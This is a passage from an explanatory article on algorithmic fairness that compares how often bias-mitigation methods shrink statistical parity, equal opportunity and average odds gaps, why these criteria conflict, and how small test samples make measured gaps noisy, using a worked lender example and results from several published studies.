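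Sharma and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, on images that many people had labelled, and on Adult, and compared it with several existing algorithms over five runs. Their curve was below those of the trained fair classifiers, as a limit should be. One algorithm's curve was even lower for statistical parity, but that algorithm calculates a looser bound that real classifiers may never reach. On Adult, the soft labels came from a logistic regression, so the curve is only as accurate as that model's probabilities. The method doesn't cover equalized odds, so it can't yet measure how much accuracy is lost by satisfying average odds.

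## Applying corrections and seeing which gap shrinks

The accuracy losses calculated so far assume that the developer finds the best possible classifier under each criterion. Most developers instead apply an existing mitigation method and measure the gaps again. A criterion is therefore also hard to satisfy in practice if the available methods often fail to shrink its gap.

### Three places to intervene

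A correction can change the training data, the training process or the finished predictions.

Reweighing changes the training data by giving each record a weight. Kamiran and Calders proposed it as a way to remove discrimination without altering anyone's label. According to Holistic AI's documentation, the weight is the share of people who would have a given combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. At the lender, half the applicants are in Group B and a fifth of all applicants are qualified, so qualified members of Group B would make up 10% of applicants if group and label were unrelated. They make up only 5%, so each of them gets a weight of 2. Qualified members of Group A get 0.67, and the unqualified get 1.14 in Group A and 0.89 in Group B. With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 0.20, so the model learns from data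 without a base-rate gap, although the applicants it later assesses still have one.

Adversarial debiasing changes how the model is trained. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two models against each other. A predictor estimates the label, and an adversary is trained to predict the person's group from the predictor's output.

1. The adversary adjusts itself to guess the group better.
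2. The predictor works out the adjustment that would most improve its own predictions.
3. It removes the part of that adjustment that lies along the adversary's direction of learning, so that it can't help the adversary by accident.
4. It adds a push that makes the adversary's guesses worse, with a strength that the developer sets.

The adversary's inputs and training data determine which fairness criterion the predictor is trained towards. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the criterion is statistical parity. If it also receives the true label, the criterion is equalized odds, and if it trains only on qualified people, the criterion is equal opportunity.

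Reject-option classification changes only the predictions within a band of scores around the cut-off, where predictions are least certain. Inside the band, everyone from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable outcome and everyone from the other group gets the unfavourable one. AIF360 lets the developer choose SPD, AOD or EOD as the gap to control, then searches for a suitable cut-off and band width. In Lale, an open-source Python library with its own interface to the method, the default settings correct for statistical parity, trying 100 cut-offs and 50 band widths and aiming for an SPD of at most 0.05 in either direction.

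### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* is the broadest comparison discussed here. Its 17 methods include versions of the same algorithm aimed at different gaps, such as three versions of reject-option classification. The researchers applied them to eight tasks drawn from Adult, COMPAS, German credit, Bank and MEPS, with seven models per task: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and four neural networks. One method worked on only six tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model. They ran each combination 50 times on fresh random splits and checked whether each gap had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

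| Measure | Combinations with a significant fall |
|---|---|
| SPD | 59% |
| EOD | 52% |
| AOD (absolute) | 50% |
| Gap in overall error rates | 24% |

Average odds comes last of the three main criteria, but only about 19 of the 938 combinations separate it from equal opportunity.

The fourth measure, the gap in the share of people who get a wrong decision, was much harder to reduce. Making a classifier's decisions more uniform closes the other gaps but can widen this one. The lender makes wrong decisions for 17.6% of Group A and 6.8% of Group B, a gap of 0.108. If it refused everybody, SPD, EOD and AOD would all be zero, but it would be wrong for 30% of Group A and 10% of Group B, a gap of 0.20.

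Counting how often each measure falls significantly favours measures that start large and vary little between splits, and statistical parity often does both. Reject-option classification allows a fairer comparison because it can be set to target each criterion. SPD and accuracy both got worse in 1.3% of the runs that targeted SPD, while AOD and accuracy both got worse in 17.3% of those that targeted AOD. This is better evidence than the nine-point difference in the table that average odds is harder to correct than statistical parity, although a gap that starts smaller also has less room to improve.

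The study also compared the corrections with a crude baseline that replaces randomly chosen predictions with the majority label until the gap shrinks. When fairness was measured by AOD and performance by accuracy, the corrections improved fairness and did better than the baseline in only 42% of runs, the lowest figure among 15 pairings of a fairness measure with a performance measure.

The corrections significantly reduced accuracy in 66% of combinations. Learning fair representations, which rewrites the features to hide each person's group, shrank gaps most often. It achieved significant improvements in 71% of cases across the four fairness measures, but caused a large, significant drop in predictive performance in 89% of cases. Reweighing caused a significant drop in only 27%.

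### Newer corrections on the same six tasks

In April 2026, Li and colleagues applied eight correction methods to the conventional classifiers whose uncorrected gaps appear earlier. The methods included adversarial debiasing, reject-option classification and several published since the 17-method study. The percentage falls below compare the eight methods' average result for each task with the uncorrected gap.

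| Task | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 40% | 3% | 21% |
| Adult, race | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| COMPAS, sex | 55% | 58% | 57% |
| COMPAS, race | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| Credit, sex | 43% | 35% | 17% |
| Credit, age | 34% | 35% | 23% |

The average odds gap is clearly the hardest to shrink only on the credit data. On Adult, the equal opportunity gap is the hardest to shrink, and on COMPAS the three gaps shrink by almost the same proportion.

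AOD's percentage fall always lies between those of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, because AOD is the mean of the two. On the credit data with sex as the protected attribute, the FPR gap barely moved, from about 0.025 to 0.023, which limited the fall in AOD. On Adult with sex, the TPR gap fell by only 3%, while the FPR gap fell by 44%, from 0.076 to 0.043. An analyst who made low income the positive class would therefore report a 44% fall in EOD instead of 3%, and would conclude that equal opportunity was the easiest of the three to improve.

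Eight methods applied to six tasks give 48 results, each averaged over four models and three splits. The criterion that appears hardest to satisfy depends on what one counts.

| | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall over the six tasks | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Results in which the gap grew | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Results within a tolerance of 0.1 | 34 | 38 | 37 |
| Results within a tolerance of 0.05 | 22 | 27 | 30 |

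Ranking the criteria by average reduction in the gap gives the same order as in the 17-method study, with equal opportunity and average odds again nearly tied. But passing a test depends on the gap that remains, and statistical parity is met least often at both tolerances because its gap starts so much larger. At a tolerance of 0.05, average odds is met most often.

Some corrections widened the gaps. With sex as the protected attribute, adversarial debiasing on COMPAS increased all three, raising SPD from 0.284 to 0.348, EOD from 0.221 to 0.269 and AOD from 0.259 to 0.329.

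Li and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4o-mini by putting 16 worked examples in the prompt, chosen in eight different ways. On Adult, AOD fell the most on average, by 50% for sex and 58% for race, compared with 41% and 50% for SPD. On the credit data, where the uncorrected gaps for age were tiny, the examples increased SPD from 0.018 to 0.068, EOD from 0.023 to 0.073 and AOD from 0.014 to 0.067.

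Earlier studies had reported better results for this kind of prompting, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers from every combination of group and label. When they moved from a balanced sample of 512 Adult records to a random one, the corrected model's average SPD rose by 138%, EOD by 50% and AOD by 36%. Balancing the test set removes the part of SPD that comes from base rates, which would explain why SPD rose most. EOD and AOD don't depend on base rates, and their rise may be partly noise, since a random sample of 512 contains only about 19 high-earning women. A developer who tests a correction on balanced data is therefore likely to overestimate its success, especially for statistical parity.

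### How the target affects the ranking

The average reductions in the gaps on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, combine results from methods that move the gaps in different directions. Hardt and colleagues' equalized-odds post-processing changes some decisions at random until both groups' error rates match.

| Adult, sex | Accuracy | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.086 |
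| Adversarial debiasing | 0.841 | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.117 |
| Reject-option classification | 0.776 | 0.036 | 0.157 | 0.118 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.826 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.026 |

Adversarial debiasing cut the statistical parity difference (SPD) by almost three quarters but more than doubled the equal opportunity difference (EOD). Post-processing for equalized odds cut EOD and the average odds difference (AOD) by more than 60% and left an SPD of 0.105, roughly the part of the original gap that came from differences in base rates.

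Averaged over all eight methods, SPD falls the most and EOD the least. Without adversarial debiasing and reject-option classification, AOD falls by an average of 40%, EOD by 35% and SPD by 28%. Either equal opportunity or statistical parity can therefore look like the hardest criterion to satisfy, depending on which methods are compared.

The gap a method closes isn't always the one it targets, as adversarial debiasing shows. Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary the true label to reach equalized odds across sexes on the Adult dataset. The gaps below are calculated from their published counts.

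| | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without debiasing | 0.172 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| With debiasing | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

Both error-rate gaps almost disappeared, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. The remaining SPD is nearly all due to base rates. Without tuning, training often settled on models closer to statistical parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by steadily increasing how strongly the model was trained against the adversary.

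AIF360's version also gives the adversary the true label, but it keeps the strength fixed, at 0.1 by default. In *Orange Fairness*, Mervič (2023) ran this version on Adult with sex as the protected attribute. SPD went from −0.178 to 0.008, close to perfect parity, while EOD went from −0.127 to 0.343 and the signed average odds difference from −0.101 to 0.190. The signs changed because the model had favoured high-earning men and now strongly favoured high-earning women. Li and colleagues also used AIF360, and their adversarial debiasing results on Adult show the same pattern.

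The adversary's formula may help explain why the predictor moves towards parity. Its inputs are the prediction, the prediction multiplied by the label, and the prediction multiplied by one minus the label. If a person's prediction is close to zero, all three are close to zero, so the adversary gets almost no information about that person's true label. Women are over-represented among people with low predictions even when the error rates are equal, because fewer of them have high incomes. The adversary can use this to predict sex, and the predictor can prevent that only by making the selection rates more alike.

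Targeting a specific gap works better for some gaps than for others. The 17-method study ranked the methods on each measure and averaged the ranks over all tasks and models, with 1 as the best rank. On SPD, the reject-option version aimed at SPD had an average rank of 4, compared with 10 and 11 for the versions aimed at AOD and EOD. But on AOD, the version aimed at SPD ranked 7th and the version aimed at AOD ranked 8th. Developers who need a small average odds gap should therefore measure it after the correction, even if they set it as the target.

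### Correlation tuning

*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, from December 2025, introduces a correction called correlation tuning. It randomly picks people in the training data who are in the advantaged group and have the favourable label, and records them as members of the other group without changing their label or other features. The simpler version moves just enough people to remove the correlation between group and label. For the lender, that means moving 125 of Group A's 300 qualified applicants. The qualified share is then 20% in both groups, with 175 out of 875 people in Group A and 225 out of 1,125 in Group B.

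Because other features can still act as proxies for the protected attribute, a second version searches for the share of people to move that gives the best total score. The score combines two measures of predictive performance with SPD, EOD and AOD, so this version targets all three fairness criteria.

The researchers compared both versions with five other methods on ten tasks and six models, with 20 runs each. Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate add artificial records to the training data. LTDD removes the parts of features related to the protected attribute, and FairMask replaces the attribute with an artificial value when the model makes predictions. MirrorFair combines the original model with one trained on data in which everyone's protected attribute is flipped.

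| Average change | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | +3.6% | −29.3% | −12.9% |
| FairGenerate | −10.6% | −43.4% | −32.9% |
| LTDD | −29.2% | −3.1% | −9.8% |
| FairMask | −24.4% | −41.3% | −41.2% |
| MirrorFair | −50.9% | −42.0% | −51.9% |
| Correlation tuning, simple | −57.4% | −40.6% | −54.6% |
| Correlation tuning, optimised | −46.9% | −51.0% | −58.1% |

SPD falls least under four of the seven methods and EOD under the other three. Averaged over all seven, AOD falls by 37%, EOD by 36% and SPD by 31%, the opposite of the order in the 17-method study. The paper's AOD formula is signed, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Averaging percentages also gives a tiny starting gap as much weight as a large one, which is how Fair-SMOTE's SPD could rise by 3.6% on average in relative terms while falling by 0.017 in absolute terms.

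For logistic regression on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the optimised version cut EOD from 0.27 to 0.02, AOD from 0.17 to 0.01 and SPD from 0.17 to 0.06. The share of high-earning women the model recognised rose from 18% to 36%, while accuracy dropped by only one percentage point. Statistical parity was then the furthest from being satisfied, even though the search had tried to reduce all three gaps.

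Correcting for one protected attribute can worsen bias on another. When the researchers corrected for one of a dataset's two protected attributes, FairGenerate raised the other's SPD by 110.5% and its AOD by 95.5% on average. Fair-SMOTE raised them by 97.2% and 92.7%. The remaining methods, including both versions of correlation tuning, changed the other attribute's gaps by less than 4%. A developer who used FairGenerate to reduce the gap between men and women could therefore roughly double the gap between racial groups.

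### One correction in eight domains

Most of these comparisons mix methods with different targets and reuse the same few datasets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, from September 2026, instead tests a single method, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight domains, including farm loans, law school admissions and school grades. ThresholdOptimizer sets separate cut-offs for each group after training. The study ran it once with statistical parity as the target and once with equalized odds, and measured each gap under its own constraint. It measured the equalized odds gap as the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, so the results don't cover average odds. When there were more than two groups, it measured each gap between the most and least favoured groups.

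The study's results cover 21 combinations of model and domain.

| | Statistical parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gap shrank | 12 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Within 0.1 before correction | 7 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Within 0.1 after correction | 12 of 21 | 10 of 21 |

The equalized odds gap shrank more often, but fewer corrected models met the usual tolerance for it. For logistic regression on the US census data, for example, the gap fell from 0.728 to 0.314, which is a large improvement but would still fail most tests. Judged by the number of passes, equalized odds is slightly harder to satisfy, as people expect of a criterion with two conditions. However, five of the 21 combinations use the same law school data, so a difference of two passes is weak evidence.

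Many of the apparent failures under statistical parity came from how the gap was measured. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a selection rate based on one person can only be 0 or 1. When the study left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the parity constraint narrowed the gap for all six COMPAS and census models, instead of only two. Two random forests had also failed because the method chose their cut-offs on their training records, which they fitted almost perfectly. When it chose the cut-offs on separate records, the gap on the school data fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363, and the same change fixed the healthcare model.

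With both checks, the parity gap shrinks in 18 of the 21 combinations. The three exceptions all started with a gap below 0.02. The study reports these checks only for the parity constraint, so the 18 can't be compared with the 15 for equalized odds.

In the farm-loan data, correcting a model that was already nearly fair made it less fair. With gradient boosting, a model built from many small decision trees, SPD rose from 0.009 to 0.031 and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.073 to 0.177, so the model no longer passed at a tolerance of 0.1. One likely cause is that the method chose cut-offs that maximise balanced accuracy. Under the parity constraint, the share of businesses predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, against an actual default rate of 5%. Before the correction, predicted rates near zero had limited how large the gaps could be.

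A gap can also shrink while treatment gets worse for every group. On data from Lending Club, an online lending platform, gradient boosting predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. After the parity correction the ratio was 0.97, or nearly equal, but the model reached it by raising the predicted default rate in every income group from under 4% to about 40%, twice the actual rate of 20%. Some of that increase comes from the change of cut-off rule rather than the fairness constraint, but the study didn't run the unconstrained version that would show how much.

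## Checking what one criterion does to the others

Correcting one gap usually changes the other two, sometimes for the worse, as adversarial debiasing did on Adult. This is partly because no useful classifier can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates when base rates differ. In experiments, though, the three gaps tend to shrink together, because most uncorrected classifiers are some way from the point where the criteria conflict.

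### Why statistical parity and equalized odds conflict

Suppose the lender satisfies equalized odds, so that both groups have the same TPR, T, and the same FPR, F. Only the base-rate part of the selection-rate gap is then left:

selection-rate gap = base-rate gap × (T − F) = 0.20 × (T − F)

For statistical parity to hold as well, the product must be zero, so either the base rates are equal or T equals F. The base rates aren't equal, so T would have to equal F. The lender would then accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, and its decisions would carry no information about who will repay.

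The lender's two TPRs average 0.55 and its two FPRs average 0.05. If a new model gave both groups those rates, the selection rates would be 0.165 + 0.035 = 0.20 in Group A and 0.055 + 0.045 = 0.10 in Group B. EOD and AOD would both be zero, but SPD would still be 0.10, down from 0.168. The random correction that changes the fewest existing decisions moves both groups to a TPR of 0.526 and an FPR of 0.070, and leaves an SPD of 0.091.

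*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* shows the conflict on the plot used for ROC curves. For a group with base rate p, all the points that give a selection rate of q lie on a straight line:

TPR = q / p − FPR × (1 − p) / p

The line slopes downwards because a group that gains false positives has to lose true positives to keep its selection rate the same. The slope depends only on the base rate, and is −2.3 for Group A and −9 for Group B. If both groups have the same selection rate q, both lines pass through the point where the FPR and the TPR equal q, since accepting a share q of the qualified and a share q of the unqualified means accepting a share q of everyone. Lines with different slopes cross only once, so this is the only point the groups can share. It is on the diagonal, where a classifier does no better than chance.

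A good classifier operates well above the diagonal, where the lines are apart. Suppose the lender's score has the same ROC curve in both groups, and the curve passes through an FPR of 0.02 with a TPR of 0.46, and an FPR of 0.10 with a TPR of 0.62. To select 15.2% of each group, its current overall selection rate, the lender has to put Group A at the first point and Group B at the second. SPD is then zero, but EOD is 0.16 and AOD is 0.12, both larger than before the correction and now in Group B's favour.

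This matters for audits without true labels. The paper notes that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a form of statistical parity for assessing risk profiling and doesn't explicitly mention error rates. An audit that compares only selection rates can find them unequal when error rates are equal, or equal when error rates differ widely. The paper recommends checking for a difference in base rates, or at least estimating one, before drawing strong conclusions from the result.

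### Equalized odds as partial equality of outcomes

Equalized odds narrows the difference in outcomes but can't remove it. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, measures this by dividing the selection-rate gap by the base-rate gap. A ratio of 0 means statistical parity, 1 means the decisions fully reproduce the difference in the data, and anything above 1 means they exaggerate it.

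Under equalized odds, the ratio is T − F. McNamara assumes that the base rates differ and that the classifier makes some mistakes but does better than chance. T − F is then strictly between 0 and 1, so the selection rates must differ in the same direction as the base rates, but by less. For the lender, the ratio falls from 0.168 / 0.20 = 0.84 to 0.50.

Somebody who supports equalized odds but objects on principle to equalizing outcomes has therefore already accepted some equalizing of outcomes. It is an odd kind of equality because it comes entirely from the classifier's mistakes. The ratio gets closer to 1 as the classifier becomes more accurate.

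The ratio also helps explain why correction affects Adult and COMPAS so differently. For the uncorrected classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, with sex as the protected attribute, it was a little over 0.9 on Adult and 2 on COMPAS. The COMPAS classifiers therefore doubled the difference in their training data. Equalized odds would leave an SPD of about 0.04 on COMPAS and about 0.10 on Adult, so all three gaps have much more room to fall together on COMPAS.

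McNamara also proves a version for approximately equal odds. If each group's TPR and FPR differ from the overall rates by at most a fraction δ, the selection-rate gap differs from its equalized-odds value by at most δ × β, where β = (sum of the base rates) × (overall TPR) + (2 − sum of the base rates) × (overall FPR). If the lender's overall TPR is 0.55 and its overall FPR is 0.05, β is 0.40 × 0.55 + 1.60 × 0.05 = 0.30. Cancelling the remaining SPD of 0.10 would then take a δ of at least one third, so at least one group's TPR or FPR would have to be at least a third higher or lower than the overall rate.

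### What it takes to combine statistical parity with equal opportunity

Equal opportunity restricts only the TPRs, so the FPRs can differ to offset the difference in base rates. Suppose both groups have a TPR of 0.55 and Group A has an FPR of 0.05. The lender then selects 165 qualified and 35 unqualified people from Group A, 200 in all. At the same TPR, it selects only 55 qualified people from Group B, so to reach 200 there it must also select 145 unqualified people, which requires an FPR of 0.161.

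SPD and EOD are now both zero, and AOD is only 0.056. The lender passes all three tests at a tolerance of 0.1 and fails only strict equalized odds, because the FPR gap is 0.111. But 165 of the 200 people selected from Group A would repay, compared with 55 of the 200 from Group B. A fairness report that listed only SPD, EOD and AOD would not show this difference in repayment.

As a share of each whole group, Group B's false positives must exceed Group A's by the base-rate gap times the TPR, which here is 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11. A lender that gets better at finding qualified people therefore has to accept more unqualified people from Group B.

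Combining statistical parity with equal FPRs instead puts the entire disparity in the TPRs, so it affects only qualified applicants. In one version of the fictional mortgage example in *Unravelling*, the bank selects 35% of each group and has an FPR of 0.30 in both. Its TPR is 0.45 for experienced workers and 0.80 for young ones, so EOD is 0.35 and AOD is 0.175. The TPR gap is so wide because only 10% of the young workers are qualified, and the extra approvals needed to equalize selection rates must all come from that small group.

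In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) systematically tested which combinations of seven definitions can hold together: statistical parity, equal TPRs, equal FPRs, equal accuracy, and three that concern how often each kind of prediction is right or how the two kinds of error compare. Each definition is an equation in the cells of the two groups' confusion matrices, so they solved the equations for each combination together and checked whether the cells and the base rates could still vary. Any two of the seven definitions can hold together, but only five of the 35 possible sets of three can, and no set of four can. They count 12 maximal sets, which are sets that can't hold if any other definition is added.

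Statistical parity belongs to only one of the five sets of three, alongside equal TPRs and equal FPRs. Defrance and De Bie explain that this is consistent with the theorem because only an essentially random classifier satisfies the set, which counts as "possible" because their test doesn't require the predictions to be related to the truth. A useful classifier that satisfies statistical parity and equal opportunity therefore can't also satisfy any of the other five definitions.

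Their calculations also put ceilings on accuracy. Statistical parity combined with equal accuracy, for example, limits each group's accuracy to 1 minus half the base-rate gap, or 90% for the lender. (An earlier version, Defrance and De Bie (2023), uses "predictive equality" for a different measure, the share of refused people who were in fact qualified. In the 2025 version the same name means equal FPRs.)

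Replacing exact parity with the four-fifths rule doesn't help much. With both groups at a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.05, the ratio of the lender's selection rates is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. To raise the ratio to 0.8 while keeping equalized odds, the lender would need an FPR of at least 41% of the TPR. At a TPR of 0.55, it would have to accept nearly 23% of unqualified applicants.

### How the gaps move in experiments

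All of this concerns gaps at or near zero. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the larger changes that corrections usually make. They applied eight mitigation methods to 32 tasks, which combined four kinds of model with eight dataset and protected-attribute pairs from Adult, COMPAS, German credit, Bank and MEPS. They ran each experiment 20 times. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the changes in SPD, EOD and AOD were positively correlated, so a method that shrank one gap a lot tended to shrink the others as well.

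Some of that correlation comes from how the measures are defined, because all three depend on the TPR gap. Chen and colleagues also use a version of AOD in which gaps with opposite signs cancel.

Their figures for each group are more informative. The privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of the combinations, and the unprivileged group's rose significantly in 64%. TPRs and FPRs followed the same pattern. Subtracting the unprivileged group's average rates from the privileged group's gives the following gaps for six of the methods. (MAAT, the only one not mentioned so far, combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness.)

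| Average over 32 tasks | Selection-rate gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.108 | 0.005 | 0.099 |
| MAAT | 0.085 | 0.020 | 0.051 |
| LTDD | 0.077 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.073 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.065 | −0.018 | 0.020 |
| Reweighing | 0.061 | −0.015 | 0.024 |

All three gaps shrink under every method, but the selection-rate gap remains the largest. Under reweighing and Fair-SMOTE, the TPR gap has reversed to slightly favour the unprivileged group, while a selection-rate gap of more than 0.06 remains, as the theorem predicts. However, the table averages signed gaps, so a method whose positive and negative gaps cancel across tasks looks fairer than it is. This cancellation probably explains much of the 0.005 figure for adversarial debiasing.

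Chen and colleagues call the pattern a zero-sum trade-off, because one group gains favourable outcomes as the other loses them. They also applied the strongest method, MirrorFair, to the unprivileged groups alone. Those groups still gained, the privileged groups lost nothing, and the overall selection rate was only 0.01 higher on average than with the method applied to everyone. A lender with a fixed budget may be unable to approve even that many more applicants.

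*FairRF* tests carry-over more cleanly because it optimises only SPD and accuracy. It flips the protected attribute for a random 10% to 100% of the training records, then trains random forests with different settings. It uses the best forests as parents for the next round and runs 25 rounds in total. The table compares the average result of its final selection with that of an ordinary tuned random forest.

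| Task | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.170 → 0.088 | 0.117 → 0.040 | 0.137 → 0.057 |
| MEPS, race | 0.094 → 0.066 | 0.091 → 0.042 | 0.066 → 0.031 |
| Adult, sex | 0.191 → 0.164 | 0.080 → 0.094 | 0.085 → 0.076 |
| Bank, age | 0.196 → 0.183 | 0.126 → 0.137 | 0.112 → 0.112 |
| Mean of all eight tasks | 0.137 → 0.104 | 0.083 → 0.063 | 0.090 → 0.064 |

On average, SPD and EOD each fell by 24% and AOD by 29%, although nothing in the search rewarded a smaller EOD or AOD. Average accuracy rose slightly. EOD rose on two tasks, but by less than its standard deviation on each. The paper's headline figures are much larger, including a 115% improvement in EOD over logistic regression. That figure exceeds 100% because the paper divides the improvement by FairRF's smaller gap. Dividing by logistic regression's gap gives a 53% reduction.

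### Where the gaps stop shrinking together

The lender example shows how these results fit with the theorem. In each row below, the average TPR stays at 0.55 and the average FPR at 0.05, while both of Group A's rates go down and both of Group B's go up. A real score might not be able to reach all of these points.

| | Group A: TPR, FPR | Group B: TPR, FPR | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
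| Original classifier | 0.60, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.02 | 0.168 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Halfway to equalized odds | 0.575, 0.065 | 0.525, 0.035 | 0.134 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Equalized odds | 0.55, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway to statistical parity | 0.525, 0.025 | 0.575, 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Statistical parity | 0.50, 0 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Every step down to the third row improves all three measures. After that, SPD can fall further only if the error-rate gaps reopen in the opposite direction. FairRF's averages on Adult and COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, are still in the range where all three measures improve together. Its SPD of 0.164 on Adult is well above the roughly 0.10 that would remain under equalized odds, and its 0.088 on COMPAS is above the corresponding 0.04. A study of mild corrections will therefore find that the criteria agree, even on data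 where a study of strong corrections may find that they conflict.

The effect on the other criteria also depends on which one is targeted. If the lender closed only its TPR gap, EOD would drop to zero and AOD to 0.03, but SPD would barely move, from 0.168 to 0.148, because few applicants are qualified. Targeting equal opportunity is therefore a poor way to improve the other criteria when the favourable label is rare. *FairFLRep*, a method by Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) for repairing trained neural networks, lets developers choose between such targets. It finds the last-layer weights that contribute most to errors about the disadvantaged group, then searches for better values, scoring each attempt on the fairness measure the developer picked. One option is labelled "Equality of Opportunity/Equalized Odds (EOD)", but its formula compares only TPRs. The FPR gap is a separate option,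 so a developer who picks EOD expecting equalized odds would probably be repairing only the TPR gap.

A developer who wants to meet several criteria at once can check beforehand whether the arithmetic allows it. If neither error-rate gap may exceed the tolerance, the two together can offset at most that much of the part of SPD that comes from base rates. Whatever is left must also be within the tolerance. Statistical parity and strict equalized odds can therefore both pass only if

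base-rate gap × (mean TPR − mean FPR) ≤ 2 × tolerance

For the lender, the left side is 0.10, so a tolerance of 0.05 is just achievable, as the fourth row of the table shows. For COMPAS with sex, it is about 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.05 is easily achievable. For Adult with sex, it is about 0.105, so a tolerance of 0.1 is also easily achievable. The optimised version of correlation tuning, which searches on all three measures, did get SPD, EOD and AOD below 0.1 in that case with logistic regression. Adult narrowly misses a tolerance of 0.05, and to meet it a developer would have to accept a model that is slightly worse at telling high earners from low earners.

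## Checking that the data can support the verdict

A test set of a few hundred people is often too small to distinguish a gap of 0.04 from one of 0.06, and that difference can decide the verdict at a tolerance of 0.05. SPD is calculated from everyone in a group, but EOD only from its qualified members. AOD uses the qualified and unqualified members separately, so it can be noisy if either subgroup is small, even when the group as a whole is large.

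### Standard errors for the lender

Suppose the lender tests its classifier on 300 people from Group B, of whom 30 are qualified and 270 are not. The standard error of a measured rate is its typical distance from the true rate. For a rate r measured on n people, the standard error is √(r(1 − r) / n).

| Group B | People counted | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 300 | √(0.068 × 0.932 / 300) | 0.015 |
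| TPR | 30 | √(0.50 × 0.50 / 30) | 0.091 |
| FPR | 270 | √(0.02 × 0.98 / 270) | 0.009 |

The TPR is about six times as noisy as the selection rate, partly because it is based on a tenth as many people and partly because rates near one half vary more than rates near zero. Averaging the TPR with the much steadier FPR roughly halves the noise, to √(0.091² + 0.009²) / 2 = 0.046, so AOD can be steadier than EOD even though it uses more rates.

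The gaps also include noise from Group A. With 300 people from that group as well, 90 of them qualified, the results are as follows. (The AOD row assumes that both error-rate gaps keep their sign.)

| Measure | True gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 0.168 | 0.029 | about 6 |
| EOD | 0.10 | 0.105 | about 1 |
| AOD | 0.08 | 0.053 | about 1.5 |

Statisticians usually treat a gap as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. The selection-rate gap in this sample would easily meet that standard, but the other two gaps would not. If the lender counted "no significant gap" as a pass, it would probably pass equal opportunity only because it had tested so few qualified people.

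Comparing the measured gap with a fixed tolerance has the opposite problem, because noise then causes failures. Take a classifier that tosses a coin for every applicant, so that all the true gaps are zero, and test it on two groups with 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people each. The chance of a measured result above 0.1 is roughly

- 4% for SPD
- 8% for AOD
- 14% for EOD
- 26% for at least one of the TPR and FPR gaps.

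A rule that requires both error-rate gaps to pass is the most likely to fail by chance, and average odds is less likely to do so than equal opportunity.

In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using 50 random samples at each of four sizes. In samples of 10,000 biographies, the gap between men's and women's selection rates for "surgeon" varied much less than the TPR gap, which changed direction in some samples. Each of these samples had only 51 female surgeons, which leaves about 15 for testing.

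Jourdan and colleagues recommend the selection-rate gap for small samples, but it is stable partly because the rates themselves are small. The models labelled only 41 of about 3,000 people in the test set as surgeons, and the gap between two rates of around 1% can't vary much in absolute terms. The estimate could still be badly wrong relative to the size of the true gap.

SPD can also mislead when the sample is small. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated outside audits of a model that predicts reoffending. The true SPD was −0.07, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 gave a positive value, so an auditor would have named the wrong group as disadvantaged. Sampling error alone would reverse the sign in only about 1% of samples of 1,000. The other reversals probably come from resampling each audit sample and retraining the model on different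 splits of the data. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) also found that fairness measures varied surprisingly widely between random splits.

### Why small samples exaggerate gaps

Noise also makes absolute gaps too large on average. If two groups have the same true rate, the measured difference averages zero because positive and negative errors cancel out. Absolute values can't cancel, so their average is above zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this for several measures of group differences and find the same upward bias in simulations of all the measures they examined.

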